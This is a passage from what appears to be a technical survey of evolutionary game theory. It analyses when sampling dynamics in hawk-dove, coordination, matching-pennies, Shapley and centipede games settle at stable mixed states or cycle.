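The eigenvalues are therefore −1 + w′ and −1 − w′. The state is asymptotically stable if |w′| is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. Arigapudi and colleagues reverse this condition in one sentence of their 2022 working paper on hawk-dove, but their calculation gives the condition stated here.

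In hawk-dove, w′ is negative, so a disturbance that both populations share always dies out, but a gap between them can grow. If the share of buyers who play hawk rises by one percentage point, the share of revising sellers who choose hawk falls by |w′| points. When |w′| is above 1, that fall is larger than the rise that caused it, and the gap widens.

At an asymmetric state, or when the two populations have different response functions, the state is stable if the product of the two slopes, which replaces (w′)², is below 1. The test for pure equilibria is a special case, because the slopes at the corners of the square equal the truncated means M₁ and M₂ up to sign.

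As p rises from 0 to 1, w falls from 1 to 0, so its average slope is −1. A symmetric state is stable only if w is flatter there than on average.

### Why equal sample sizes make the response too steep

Under action sampling with a common sample size k, an agent chooses hawk after seeing at most m hawks. Differentiating w gives

|w′(p)| = k × Pr(exactly m hawks among k−1 opponents).

When p rises slightly, agents see hawks in place of a few of the doves they would have seen. One such replacement changes an agent's choice only if exactly m of her other k−1 observations are hawks, and the replacement can occur in any of her k observations.

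The number of hawks among k−1 opponents can take k values, from 0 to k−1, so the average probability of a value is 1/k. The response is therefore steeper than average wherever the probability of exactly m hawks exceeds 1/k. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that this holds for every k of at least 2 at the symmetric stationary state, which lies close to where the response is steepest.

The proof is short when a single hawk is enough to make an agent play dove. Then m = 0 and w(p) = (1−p)ᵏ, and the slope of w at the stationary state p\* has absolute value kp\*/(1−p\*), which is above 1 if p\* > 1/(k+1). At p = 1/(k+1), w equals (k/(k+1))ᵏ, which is at least 0.36, while p is at most 1/3. Since w is above p there, p\* must be greater than 1/(k+1), so the stationary state is unstable.

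In the game with g = l = 1/4, the slope at the symmetric state is −1.24 when everyone samples two opponents, −1.40 with three, −1.82 with five and −3.5 with 21. With very large samples, w is almost a step function, as under the best-response dynamic, and any small gap between the populations grows quickly.

In their 2025 paper on coordination games, Arigapudi and colleagues extend the result to all two-action games with two strict equilibria. The two players may have different payoffs, and the two populations may have different sample sizes, as long as everyone within a population has the same sample size and it is greater than 1. There is then at most one interior stationary state, and it is unstable.

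Their argument uses the standard coordination form, in which response functions rise from 0 to 1. A state is stationary if p₁ = w₁(w₂(p₁)), so they count how often this combined response crosses the diagonal. They show that it bends upwards first and then downwards, changing curvature at most once. Crossing the diagonal twice between the two corners would require at least two changes, so it crosses at most once. At least one pure equilibrium is stable because nobody relies on a single observation. Two neighbouring stationary states cannot both be stable, so the interior state next to that equilibrium is not stable.

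The case in which every agent has one observation is borderline. The agents' response then has a slope of exactly −1 everywhere, so hawk-dove has a line of stationary states.

### A stable mixture of one and three observations

Unequal sample sizes can change this. Take g = l = 1/4 again, and suppose that three quarters of each population sample one opponent and the other quarter sample three. Both pure equilibria are then unstable, with a product of truncated means of 9/8. The response function is

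w(p) = ¾(1−p) + ¼(1−p)³,

and it equals p at about 0.452. Its slope there is −¾ − ¾(1−p)², or about −0.975, so the symmetric state passes the test, though narrowly. Arigapudi and colleagues note that it is globally stable, which means that the populations reach it from every state other than the two pure equilibria.

| | Mixed Nash equilibrium | Stable mixed state |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hawks | 0.250 | 0.452 |
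| Payoff to hawk | 0.938 | 0.685 |
| Payoff to dove | 0.938 | 0.887 |
| Encounters between two hawks | 6.3% | 20.4% |
| Average payoff | 0.938 | 0.796 |

When g equals l, two matched players earn 2 in total unless both are hawks, so the average payoff is 1 − p². In this case sampling errors more than triple the number of failed deals. Either pure equilibrium would give an average payoff of 1, but the payoffs would be very unequal.

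Most of the hawks are agents with one observation. About 55 per cent of those agents see a dove and become hawks, whereas only 16 per cent of agents with three observations see three doves.

A small gap between buyers and sellers closes at a rate of only 0.025, so it takes about 28 revisions per agent to halve. In a finite population, random fluctuations could therefore keep the two sides noticeably apart for long periods.

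Stability also depends on the share of agents with one observation. Suppose this share is a and all other agents have three observations. The symmetric state is stable only if a is above about 0.60, and the pure equilibria are stable if a is below 0.5. Between these values neither is stable, and the populations settle at an asymmetric mixed state. With a = 0.55, for example, one population ends up with 83 per cent hawks and the other with 9 per cent. This state is stable because the product of the slopes there is 0.97, which is below one. It is close to a pure equilibrium, and payoffs differ greatly between the two populations.

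### Combining small samples with very large ones

Very large samples flatten the response more effectively, even though a population made up only of well-informed agents has the steepest response. An agent with a thousand observations almost never misjudges whether the opponents' hawk share p is above or below the threshold μ, unless p is close to μ. Away from μ, all such agents choose the same action and keep choosing it when p changes a little, so they add almost nothing to the slope.

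Only the agents with small samples still respond. If they make up a share q and each has k observations, the slope cannot exceed qk, so q below 1/k is enough for stability. The stationary state must also lie away from μ. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that it does if g is close enough to 0 or l is close enough to 1, and if the other agents' samples are large enough. The 2025 paper on coordination games describes the same effect by noting that mixing small and large samples can give the slope two peaks instead of one. In many cases the stationary state lies near the low point between them.

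A simple case is a symmetric coordination game in standard form with u₁ = u₂ = 1.5. Suppose 55 per cent of each population sample two opponents, and everyone else knows the opponents' behaviour almost exactly. An agent who samples two opponents plays the first action if at least one of them does. A well-informed agent plays it only if more than 40 per cent of opponents do.

When nearly everyone plays the second action, each rare user of the first is seen by two agents on average, and 55 per cent of agents respond, so the first action's share grows by a factor of 1.1 with each round of revision. Growth slows as the first action spreads, because more agents see it twice and a second sighting has no further effect. It stops when 18 per cent of each population play the first action, because 33 per cent of agents with two observations then see it at least once, and 55 per cent of 33 per cent is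 18 per cent. The slope at this state is 0.9, which is below 1, so the state is stable. The well-informed agents keep playing the second action, since 18 per cent is far below the 40 per cent at which they would switch. Arigapudi and colleagues note that the same happens for any share of two-observation agents between 0.5 and 0.6.

The general theorem covers games in which both u₁ and u₂ are above 1, which excludes hawk-dove games, where u₂ = 1/u₁. If every sample in population i has fewer than uᵢ + 1 observations, and some agents in each population have at least two observations, then greatly enlarging the samples of a suitable share of each population creates a stable interior state. The theorem does not guarantee much miscoordination, though 30 per cent of pairs miscoordinate in the example.

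Another theorem covers games, including hawk-dove, in which the players prefer different equilibria in the standard form. For any initial distribution of sample sizes, if u₁ and 1/u₂ are large enough, greatly enlarging the samples of half of each population creates a stable interior state in which at least half of all pairs miscoordinate.

Arigapudi and colleagues illustrate such a state with a game in which u₁ = 20 and u₂ = 1/20, and half of each population have three observations while the other half have 1,000. The stable state is (0.77, 0.23), and 65 per cent of pairs miscoordinate. Written as a hawk-dove game with g = l = 20/21, the same game has 77 per cent hawks on each side in this state. Agents with 1,000 observations almost always play hawk, because the hawk share is well below the threshold of 95 per cent. Agents with three observations play dove only if all three opponents are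 hawks, which happens to 46 per cent of them. These agents are half of the population and supply all of its doves, who make up 23 per cent of the population.

Both pure equilibria are also stable in this example, because every agent has at least two observations. Two unstable interior states, at (0.47, 0.05) and (0.95, 0.53), separate the stable mixed state from the pure equilibria. The mixed state can attract a large share of starting points. In a similar game with g = l = 0.95, where 30 per cent of agents have two observations and the rest have 50, Arigapudi and colleagues calculate that the symmetric mixed state attracts about 88 per cent of the unit square.

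The next table compares three stable states with the mixed Nash equilibria of the same games. The middle row shows the game with g = l = 5/6, in which both pure equilibria are unstable.

| Game | Sample sizes | Slope | Hawks, stable state | Hawks, mixed Nash | Average payoff, stable state | Average payoff, mixed Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = l = 1/4 | 75% with 1, 25% with 3 | −0.98 | 45% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
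| g = l = 5/6 | half with 1, half with 5 | −0.90 | 63% | 83% | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| g = l = 20/21 | half with 3, half with 1,000 | −0.89 | 77% | 95% | 0.41 | 0.09 |

In these examples, sampling errors move the hawk share closer to one half. Fights therefore become more common when the mixed Nash equilibrium has few hawks and less common when it has many.

### How the result survives large samples

If the payoffs are fixed and everyone's samples are large enough, the populations converge to a pure equilibrium from almost every initial state, as they do under the best-response dynamic. The theorem for large u₁ and 1/u₂ seems to contradict this, since the initial samples can be arbitrarily large.

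The two statements take limits in a different order. For any minimum sample size, Arigapudi and colleagues can find payoffs extreme enough to make miscoordination stable even when everyone's sample exceeds that minimum. Whether a sample is large enough depends on what the agent has to find out. With g = l = 20/21, she must judge whether the hawk share is above or below 95 per cent, which she cannot do with three observations. More extreme payoffs move the threshold closer to 100 per cent, and eventually any given sample is too small.

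The payoffs must become extreme very quickly as the number of observations grows, however. If half of each population have k observations, the proof requires u₁ and 1/u₂ to be above 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1, which is 15 for k = 3 and 2,047 for k = 10. The stable state is also different at k = 10, with hawks making up more than 99.9 per cent of one population and about half of the other. The symmetric state has a slope of about −1.5 and is unstable. Just over half of all pairs miscoordinate, consistent with the theorem, but only in a game where a dove who meets a hawk earns practically nothing. The theorem is therefore mainly relevant to populations in which some people have very little information. It gives much less reason to expect stable miscoordination when everyone is moderately well informed.

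### Other kinds of noise and larger games

Arigapudi and colleagues find a similar effect when agents know the opponents' behaviour but respond to it imperfectly. Under the logit dynamic, revising agents follow the same noisy choice rule as in Osawa's model but apply it to actual instead of estimated payoffs, and η again measures the noise. Since any population mixes its actions when there is enough noise, the interesting question is how little noise is needed.

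The numerical examples are two coordination games, one with u₁ = u₂ = 2.5 and one with u₁ = 1/u₂ = 5. If everyone has the same η, a stable state in which each action has a share of at least 10 per cent requires η = 1. At that level, 27 per cent of revising agents choose the first action even when no opponent plays it and it earns nothing. If 55 per cent of agents have η = 0.55 and the others have η = 0.01, a mixed state is also stable, but only 8 per cent of revising agents make this mistake. In the first game, 21 per cent of each population play the first action in the stable mixed state.

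The slope test explains the difference. At 21 per cent, the agents with little noise all choose the second action and don't react to small changes. Only the noisier agents react. They make up 55 per cent of the population, and the overall slope is about 0.83. These are only numerical examples, but they suggest that unequal noise matters more than sampling itself.

The result also extends to minimum-effort games, where high effort is worthwhile only if everyone in a group makes it. Low effort earns 1. High effort earns 2−c if all the others also choose it, and 1−c if they do not. Suppose that some agents observe the lowest effort in each of k past rounds, with k below 1/(1−c), and that the rest observe many more rounds. The less informed agents then choose low effort if they see it in even one round, while the better informed agents estimate more accurately the chance that everyone else will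 choose high effort. For a suitable mix of the two types of agent, both effort levels persist in a stable state.

### Payoff sampling with equal numbers of trials

Arigapudi and Heller show that under payoff sampling, an interior state of the hawk-dove game can be stable even if everyone tries each action the same small number of times.

In the game with g = l = 2/3, for example, let everyone have k = 2. Hawk wins if neither of a buyer's hawk trials meets a hawk. It also wins if one of them does and at least one of her dove trials meets a hawk. So

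w(p) = (1−p)² + 2p(1−p)[1 − (1−p)²].

The symmetric stationary state has 57.9 per cent hawks, compared with 66.7 per cent in the mixed Nash equilibrium. The slope there is −0.69, so the state is stable. Both pure equilibria are unstable and there is no other interior stationary state, so the populations reach the symmetric one from every state except the pure equilibria. A hawk earns 0.70 and a dove 0.61. The average payoff is 0.67, compared with 0.56 in the mixed Nash equilibrium, because two hawks meet in 33 per cent of encounters instead of 44 per cent.

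Action sampling gives the opposite result in the same game with the same k. The response function is then 1 − p², and its slope at the symmetric state is −1.24.

The difference arises because buyers test hawk and dove in separate trials. Suppose the share of hawks among sellers rises by one percentage point from 57.9 per cent. More buyers meet hawks in their hawk trials, which on its own would reduce the share of revising buyers who choose hawk by 1.10 points. But more buyers also meet hawks in their dove trials, which makes dove look worse and adds 0.41 points to hawk's share. The net fall is 0.69 points. Under action sampling, buyers evaluate both actions against the same sample. Each additional hawk in it lowers the estimated payoff of both actions but always lowers hawk's more, so it can only push the buyer towards dove.

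Arigapudi and colleagues note that under action sampling, the choice depends on one binomial variable, whose sensitivity to p has a single peak near the stationary state. Under payoff sampling, they explain, it depends on the difference between two binomial variables, which can have two peaks with a flatter stretch between them.

The 2022 working paper shows how far this goes when hawks gain a lot from doves and doves lose a lot to hawks. If g and l are both above 1 − 1/k, hawk wins exactly when its trials meet more than half as many doves as the dove trials do. The response function then no longer depends on the exact payoffs. (The paper prints the condition as g and l above 1/k, but its formula for w needs the higher bound.) The working paper reports these values:

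| Trials of each action | Share of hawks | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.9% | −0.69 |
| 3 | 62.0% | −0.62 |
| 5 | 67.2% | −0.69 |
| 10 | 74.1% | −0.84 |
| 15 | 77.8% | −0.93 |
| 19 | 79.9% | −0.99 |
| 20 | 80.3% | steeper than −1 |

The symmetric state is stable when everyone uses the same k from 2 to 19, and unstable when the common k is 20 or more. With many trials, w again approaches a step function. The same theorem establishes stability when players use different numbers of trials, up to five, provided not everyone has k = 1. The authors attribute the limit of five to their method of proof, since their calculations show stable symmetric states for many distributions that include larger numbers.

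The threshold of 20 does not apply to games with more moderate payoffs. When g = l = 0.4 and k = 2, the symmetric state is globally stable, as shown in a phase diagram in a 2025 presentation by Arigapudi and Heller. When k = 5 in the same game, the slope is about −1.07 and the state is unstable.

The symmetric state and both pure equilibria can be stable at the same time. When g = l = 0.85 and everyone tries each action three to six times, all three are stable, and the outcome depends on where the populations start.

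The working paper also compares the two rules numerically, in games where g equals l. It combines ten values of g with 36 distributions of sample sizes, for 360 cases per rule. A quarter of the distributions give everyone the same sample size, between 2 and 30. The others are uniform up to some maximum or combine two sizes, either 1 and 5 or 2 and 30.

| Outcome from all or almost all starting states | Action sampling | Payoff sampling |
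|---|---|---|
| A pure equilibrium | 90% | about 50% |
| The symmetric mixed state | 10% | about 40% |
| Asymmetric mixed states, or a result that depends on the start | none | about 10% |

In every case where action sampling leads to the symmetric state, the sample sizes are unequal, g is far from one half, and payoff sampling leads there too. The percentages depend on which cases the authors chose to include, so they are not estimates of how common stable mixing is in practice. They do show that payoff sampling produces it much more readily than action sampling. The authors also simulated ten randomly chosen cases 100 times each, with populations of 1,000 agents, and the results were qualitatively the same.

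Payoff sampling also produces stable mixing in games other than hawk-dove. In the prisoner's dilemma that Arigapudi and colleagues study, two trials of each action lead to 28 per cent cooperation, and the slope at this stationary state is about 0.34.

### Would badly informed agents learn or disappear?

At a stable mixed state, agents with small samples often choose the worse action. They might collect more data, copy others who do better, or leave the market, which could make the state disappear. Arigapudi and colleagues raise this objection and offer two replies.

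One reply is that many markets have a steady inflow of inexperienced people. In housing markets, for example, first-time buyers and sellers deal with professional investors. Reliable information may be expensive or hard to get, partly because estate agents have their own biases. Individuals may learn, but newcomers replace them, so the share of people who rely on small samples stays roughly constant.

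The other reply is psychological. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a "law of small numbers", the mistaken belief that a small sample closely resembles the population it comes from. People who believe this see little reason to collect more data.

Both replies explain why people might rely on few observations, but agents can improve their choices without sampling more opponents. In the game with g = l = 1/4, an agent with one observation earns 0.776 on average at the stable state, and an agent with three earns 0.854. Someone who ignores the sample and always plays dove earns 0.887. A newcomer would therefore do better by copying experienced people on her own side of the market, 84 per cent of whom are doves. She can do this even if data about the other side is hard to get or she trusts small samples too much. The replies are most convincing where people cannot see how others on their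 own side behave or what they earn.

The objection also matters more when the state needs more badly informed agents to remain stable. In this game, at least 60 per cent of each population must rely on a single observation, and the symmetric state would become unstable if a modest number of them learned.

In the game with g = l = 20/21, a much smaller group can keep the mixed state stable. Agents with three observations lose about 19 per cent of the payoff they could earn, so they too have a reason to learn. But even if their share fell from a half to a tenth, the symmetric state would remain stable, with 92 per cent hawks. An inflow of newcomers could easily maintain a group of that size. Arigapudi and colleagues emphasise this case, in which most agents observe the opponents' behaviour perfectly and a small minority keeps the mixed state stable, provided that g is far enough from one half.

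Under payoff sampling with equal k, all agents make the same number of trials, so there is no better-informed group to drive out the others. Each agent could still gain by making more trials than the rest, but the mixed state may persist even if everyone does so. In a game with g = l = 0.96, it remains stable as the common number of trials rises from 2 to 19, while the hawk share increases from 58 to 80 per cent. From three trials upwards, however, the pure equilibria are also stable, so a large enough shock could move the populations to one of them permanently.

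## When sampling dynamics cycle and when they cannot

Populations that respond to each other may never settle. Buyers react to sellers, sellers react to the buyers' new behaviour, and the shares could cycle forever. In hawk-dove, however, every path ends at a stationary state. The same is true of every game with two actions per player, provided that agents in each population sample only the other population.

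### Why two actions rule out cycles

Let x and y be the shares of populations 1 and 2 that play their first action. Under either sampling rule,

dx/dt = w₁(y) − x and dy/dt = w₂(x) − y.

The system has divergence −2 everywhere, so any small rectangle of starting states loses area at rate 2. Two states with the same y but different x have the same inflow w₁(y), so the gap between them in x shrinks at rate 1 as agents leave their old actions. The rectangle thus loses width at rate 1 and, for the same reason, height at rate 1. The responses w₁ and w₂ also shear it, but shearing does not change its area. After one unit of time, only 13.5 per cent of the area remains.

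Suppose that some path formed a closed loop. Paths cannot cross, so no state could enter or leave the region inside the loop. That region would then keep its area, which is impossible if every region shrinks. Bendixson's criterion rules out closed loops on these grounds. Dulac's extension lets one rescale both equations by a positive function first, as in the earlier argument about the replicator dynamic.

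In a bounded part of the plane, a path that approaches neither a stationary state nor a closed loop must approach a closed chain of paths connecting stationary states. Such a chain also encloses a region of constant area, so the same argument excludes it. If the stationary states are isolated points, every path must therefore converge to one of them. Arigapudi and colleagues mention the Bendixson–Dulac theorem as another way to prove convergence in hawk-dove, but they prefer a direct geometric proof.

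The argument does not depend on payoffs, sample sizes or the mix of sample sizes. It also holds if one population revises faster than the other. It does not apply to the replicator dynamic, which preserves area after rescaling and can therefore have closed loops.

### A matching game that settles away from Nash

Games like matching pennies are the natural candidates for cycles, because at every pair of actions one player would gain by switching. Suppose player 1 earns 2 if both play a, 1 if both play b, and 0 otherwise, while player 2 earns 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match.

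| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: a** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: b** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 is indifferent when 2y = 1 − y, and player 2 when x = 1 − x. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (1/2, 1/3).

Let everyone sample the actions of two opponents and split ties evenly. An agent of population 1 prefers a if more than a third of her sample plays it, so a single sighting is enough. An agent of population 2 prefers a after seeing no a, prefers b after seeing two, and tosses a coin after seeing one. The response functions are

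w₁(y) = 1 − (1−y)² and w₂(x) = (1−x)² + x(1−x) = 1 − x.

At a stationary state, y = 1 − x, and so x = 1 − x². The solution is x ≈ 0.618 and y ≈ 0.382.

| | Nash equilibrium | Action sampling, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population 1 playing a | 0.500 | 0.618 |
| Share of population 2 playing a | 0.333 | 0.382 |
| Population 1's payoffs from a and b | 0.667, 0.667 | 0.764, 0.618 |
| Population 2's payoffs from a and b | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.382, 0.618 |
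| Average payoffs, populations 1 and 2 | 0.667, 0.500 | 0.708, 0.528 |

Both populations earn more on average than in the Nash equilibrium, although many of their members choose the worse action. If the populations start at the Nash equilibrium, they leave it at once, because 5/9 of revising agents in population 1 and half of those in population 2 choose a. Payoff sampling with one trial of each action leads to another state, about (0.56, 0.44).

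The slopes of the two responses at the stationary state are 1.24 and −1, which gives eigenvalues of −1 ± 1.11i. The imaginary part makes paths spiral, and the real part makes deviations shrink at rate 1. One full turn takes about 5.7 units of time, by which point less than half a per cent of the original deviation remains, so the spiral is hard to see. Larger samples make the responses steeper and the rotation faster, but deviations still shrink at rate 1. With 100 observations, a turn takes about 0.8 units of time, and close to half of the deviation remains afterwards.

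In any game of this kind, one response curve rises and the other falls, so they cross exactly once. The populations reach that crossing point from every starting state.

Under the replicator dynamic, the same game gives

dx/dt = x(1−x)(3y−1) and dy/dt = y(1−y)(1−2x).

The quantity x(1−x)y(1−y)² stays constant along every path of the monotone dynamic. It is largest at the Nash equilibrium, and its contour lines are closed loops around that point, so the populations circle the equilibrium without converging to it. Their average shares over a full loop are exactly the equilibrium shares, 1/2 and 1/3. Action sampling, by contrast, converges to a point other than the Nash equilibrium.

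However, observed rotation is weak evidence against sampling, because random fluctuations in a finite population keep disturbing the state, and each disturbance starts another partial rotation. *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2×2 games* (2012) tests for cycles in laboratory games between two populations of four people each and compares them with two versions of the replicator dynamic. With only four people in a population, one person switching strategies changes the share playing each strategy by 25 percentage points.

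### When some agents copy their own side

The no-cycle argument needs the inflow w₁ to be independent of x, and imitation breaks this condition. Kaniovski, Kryazhimskiy and Young (2000), in *Adaptive dynamics in games played by heterogeneous populations*, combine best responders with conformists, who do what the majority does, and nonconformists, who do the opposite. Play in two-action games converges to a Nash equilibrium when everyone is a best responder, but even an arbitrarily small share of the other types can make it approach a limit cycle, a closed loop that attracts nearby paths.

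An earlier version, *Learning Equilibria in Games Played by Heterogeneous Populations* (Kaniovski, Kryazhimskii and Young 1997), describes the agents' information in more detail. It starts from fictitious play, in which agents best respond to the full record of the other side's actions. In this version, each agent knows only a random sample of past actions and sometimes imitates her own population. Drawing on the whole record instead of current behaviour changes the speed of the dynamic but not its paths, so a simple example with current behaviour shows the same mechanism.

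Take matching pennies, where each player earns 1 for a win, and let everyone sample an odd number k of agents. A share q of each population are conformists, who sample their own side and copy the majority. The rest sample the other side and best respond. If M(p) is the chance that most of a sample play a when a share p of the sampled population does, then

dx/dt = (1−q)M(y) + qM(x) − x,
dy/dt = (1−q)[1−M(x)] + qM(y) − y.

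When q is below one half, the only stationary state is the Nash equilibrium (1/2, 1/2). If s is the slope of M at 1/2, the eigenvalues at this equilibrium are −1 + qs ± i(1−q)s. Conformists respond to a deviation in their own population by adding to it. When qs exceeds 1, they add to the deviation faster than revisions by deviating agents reduce it, so the equilibrium is unstable. The paths stay inside the square and have no other stationary state to approach, so they must approach a closed loop.

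The slope s grows only like the square root of k, so rare conformists need large samples to cause a cycle. If a fifth of each population are conformists, 39 observations are enough. With a tenth, it takes 157, and with one per cent, about 15,700. The loop is also small when conformists are rare. For very large samples, each share swings between 1/2 − q and 1/2 + q, which is between 49 and 51 per cent when one agent in a hundred is a conformist.

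This helps to reconcile the two theorems in *Adaptive dynamics in games played by heterogeneous populations*, which at first seem to conflict. The first theorem is that the outcome is close to the dynamically stable Nash equilibria when there are few imitators. The second applies to games whose only equilibrium is mixed, with an equilibrium share of exactly 1/2 in at least one population. In these games, the process fails to converge to the equilibrium if the samples are large enough, however rare the imitators are. The value 1/2 matters because a majority rule is most sensitive when a population is evenly split. At an equilibrium share of 1/3, conformists with large samples would nearly all choose the same action and hardly react to small changes.

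The result seems more a warning about the no-cycle theorem than a prediction of visible cycles. It is realistic for newcomers to copy experienced people on their own side, but a few such newcomers move the state only slightly. Learning from a finite record of past play can also produce cycles, because current shares then no longer determine how agents respond.

### Shapley's game

With three actions per player, each population has two independent shares, so the state moves in four dimensions. Volumes still shrink under the sampling rules, now at rate 4. But a loop in four dimensions encloses no volume, so this shrinking no longer rules out cycles.

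Lloyd Shapley published the classic example of a cycle in 1964. Player 1 wants to match player 2, and player 2 wants to be one step ahead, with A following C:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: C** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players use each action a third of the time. Shapley showed that fictitious play does not converge to it. Under the corresponding best-response dynamic, the populations approach a cycle in which every action's share moves between about 13 and 59 per cent. Each cycle takes about 2.3 units of time.

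*Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation* (Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer, 1995) compares such loops with time averages of the replicator dynamic and proves that their long-run behaviour is the same in certain games. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2008) uses the average over such a loop to predict play when the Nash equilibria are mixed and unstable under learning similar to fictitious play. In Shapley's game this average is one third for each action, as in the Nash equilibrium, so an observer could not detect the cycle from average frequencies alone.

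The Nash equilibrium is stationary under action sampling with evenly split ties, by symmetry. To test its stability, suppose that the share of opponents who play one action rises by one percentage point and the shares playing the other two each fall by half a point. Let s be the resulting rise, in percentage points, in the share of revising agents who choose the best response to that action. Linearising the dynamic gives a growth rate of −1 + s/2 for the most persistent deviations from equilibrium.

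| Observations k | Response s | Growth rate of deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 1.67 | −0.17 |
| 6 | 1.85 | −0.07 |
| 7 | 2.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 2.11 | 0.06 |

The Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable when everyone has at most six observations and unstable when everyone has seven or more, since s never falls as k rises. With a single observation, the dynamic is linear and the populations converge to the exact Nash equilibrium from every starting state.

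The factor of one half comes from how far the two populations' responses together rotate a disturbance. In a coordination game they don't rotate it, so it grows if s is above 1. In a two-action matching game they reverse it, which amounts to a quarter-turn per response. A push at right angles moves the state around the equilibrium but not away from it, so no slope is steep enough to cause instability. In Shapley's game the responses rotate the disturbance by a third of a turn, or 60 degrees each, and half the strength of a push at that angle is directed outwards.

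The instability from seven observations onwards is an exact result about sampling, but the claim that the populations then cycle is an inference from the best-response dynamic. Action sampling approaches that dynamic as samples grow, and a loop that attracts all nearby paths normally survives small changes to a dynamic. The populations should therefore keep moving indefinitely close to Shapley's loop when k is large enough. The linear calculation does not determine how large k must be, or where the populations go when everyone has seven or ten observations.

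### Cooperation in the centipede game

Numerical work on the centipede game has found cycles under sampling itself. Two players take turns to stop or continue. Continuing costs the player 1 and gives the other player 3, and the game ends when someone stops or after the last decision. With four decisions, two for each player, the payoffs are:

| | Player 2 stops at once | Player 2 stops at her second turn | Player 2 never stops |
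|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stops at once** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 stops at his second turn** | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 never stops** | −1, 3 | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

The last mover gains by stopping, so the player before her should stop first, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier move. Player 1 stops at the first move in every Nash equilibrium.

Osborne and Rubinstein show that this outcome becomes rare in long games if players try each strategy once. Let each player have T turns, and let p and r be the shares of players 1 and 2 who stop at their first turn. For player 1, stopping at once does best only if he meets a partner who stops immediately in all T of his other trials, so p = rᵀ. If p is large, player 2 rarely gets to move and her T + 1 strategies usually tie, which gives r ≤ 1 − p + pᵀ⁺¹/(T+1). A large p would therefore require r to be close to 1, but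 the inequality would keep r well below 1, so p must go to zero as T grows in every S(1) equilibrium. The bound on p falls slowly, and with ten turns each it still allows about one in six of those in the role of player 1 to stop at once.

*Best experienced payoff dynamics and cooperation in the centipede game* (Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2019) obtains much sharper results and also analyses the dynamics. It breaks ties in favour of stopping sooner, which makes universal stopping a stationary state and favours it as much as possible. Even so, when agents try each strategy once, all nearby paths move away from that state in every centipede game with at least three decisions.

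In the four-decision game, let a small share e of each population use each of the two more cooperative strategies. A revising player 2 adopts "never stop" if the partner she meets when trying it is more cooperative than those she meets in her other trials. This happens with probability about 2e, so the strategy's share grows at rate 1, like the share of givers in the book-exchange game. More generally, cooperation grows at rate √(mn) − 1 when the players have m and n turns. The rate is 3 with eight decisions and zero with two, in which case all paths lead to stopping.

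For games with three to six decisions, Sandholm and colleagues compute the stationary states exactly. There is one besides universal stopping, and it is asymptotically stable. From four decisions upwards, it hardly depends on the length of the game:

| Strategy | Player with the second-to-last decision | Player with the last decision |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 38% | 24% |
| Stop at own last turn | 50% | 42% |
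| Stop at own second-to-last turn | 11% | 34% |

In the four-decision game, this state gives player 1 an average payoff of 0.90 and player 2 an average of 2.74, compared with zero if player 1 always stops. With six decisions, only about three in a billion first movers stop immediately. Numerical calculations show the same pattern for games with up to 20 decisions.

The evidence that nearly all paths lead to this state is strong but mostly numerical. For games with three decisions, Sandholm and colleagues verified exactly that the squared distance to the state always falls, leaving out the shares of players who stop immediately. For games with 4 to 20 decisions, they checked this at a billion random points per game and found no exceptions.

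### From stable cooperation to cycles

In the four-decision game, universal stopping is asymptotically stable from five trials onwards. With k trials, a first mover who never stops and meets one fully cooperative partner earns 4 in that trial and loses 1 in each of the other k − 1, so his total is positive only if k is at most 4. This stability has little practical importance. For up to 100 trials, fewer than one in 10,000 starting states lead to universal stopping, and a change of behaviour by 0.2 per cent of first movers is enough to upset it.

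Cooperation can persist even with surprisingly many trials. With k = 32, the populations can still settle at a state where 79 per cent of first movers continue. At that state, player 2 earns an average of 2.00 by never stopping and 2.21 by stopping at her last turn, which never earns her less. But the difference between the two averages over 32 trials has a standard deviation of 0.37, so never stopping has the higher average about 28 per cent of the time.

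In the calculations, the dynamics converge to a cycle instead for some values of k above 34 and for all values from 51 to 100. Sandholm and colleagues also find a cycle at k = 200.

| Trials of each strategy | First movers who continue, over the cycle |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50–83% |
| 100 | 28–70% |
| 200 | 16–45% |

The payoffs suggest a mechanism for the cycles. When most first movers continue once and then stop, second movers do best by stopping at their first turn. Once more than two thirds of second movers do so, first movers do better by stopping at once, and more of them do. Second movers then move less often, which brings the average payoffs of their strategies closer together. Their trials therefore distinguish less reliably between the strategies, and more of them continue by mistake, until first movers again do better by continuing.

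With exact information, the best-response dynamic would lead every path to the Nash equilibria, where player 1 always stops. The cycles move toward these equilibria as k grows, but are still far from them at 200 trials.

*"Test two, choose the better" leads to high cooperation in the Centipede game* (Izquierdo and Izquierdo Millán, 2022) studies a less demanding rule than testing every strategy dozens of times. In the simulation model that Izquierdo and Izquierdo published for this work, a revising agent tries her current strategy and one randomly chosen alternative k times each, and switches only if the alternative earns more in total. One trial of each again leads to a highly cooperative state from almost every start, and larger numbers of trials produce cycles of mostly cooperative play. The cycles therefore do not depend on agents testing every strategy.

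Cycles limit what one can learn from stationary states. Osborne and Rubinstein prove for symmetric games that if S(k) equilibria converge as k grows, their limit is a Nash equilibrium. But a fixed-point theorem guarantees only that a stationary state exists, and Sandholm and colleagues warn that there may be no stable one for the populations to reach. Even well-informed populations therefore may not end up near Nash play.

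## Which Nash equilibrium sampling picks without random mistakes

When a game has several strict equilibria, the starting state determines which one monotone dynamics reach. Small samples can remove this dependence. If seeing a rare action once is enough to make it look like the best response, the action spreads and the populations reach the same equilibrium from almost every starting state. This happens without experiments or random mistakes, as long as agents respond correctly to small samples.

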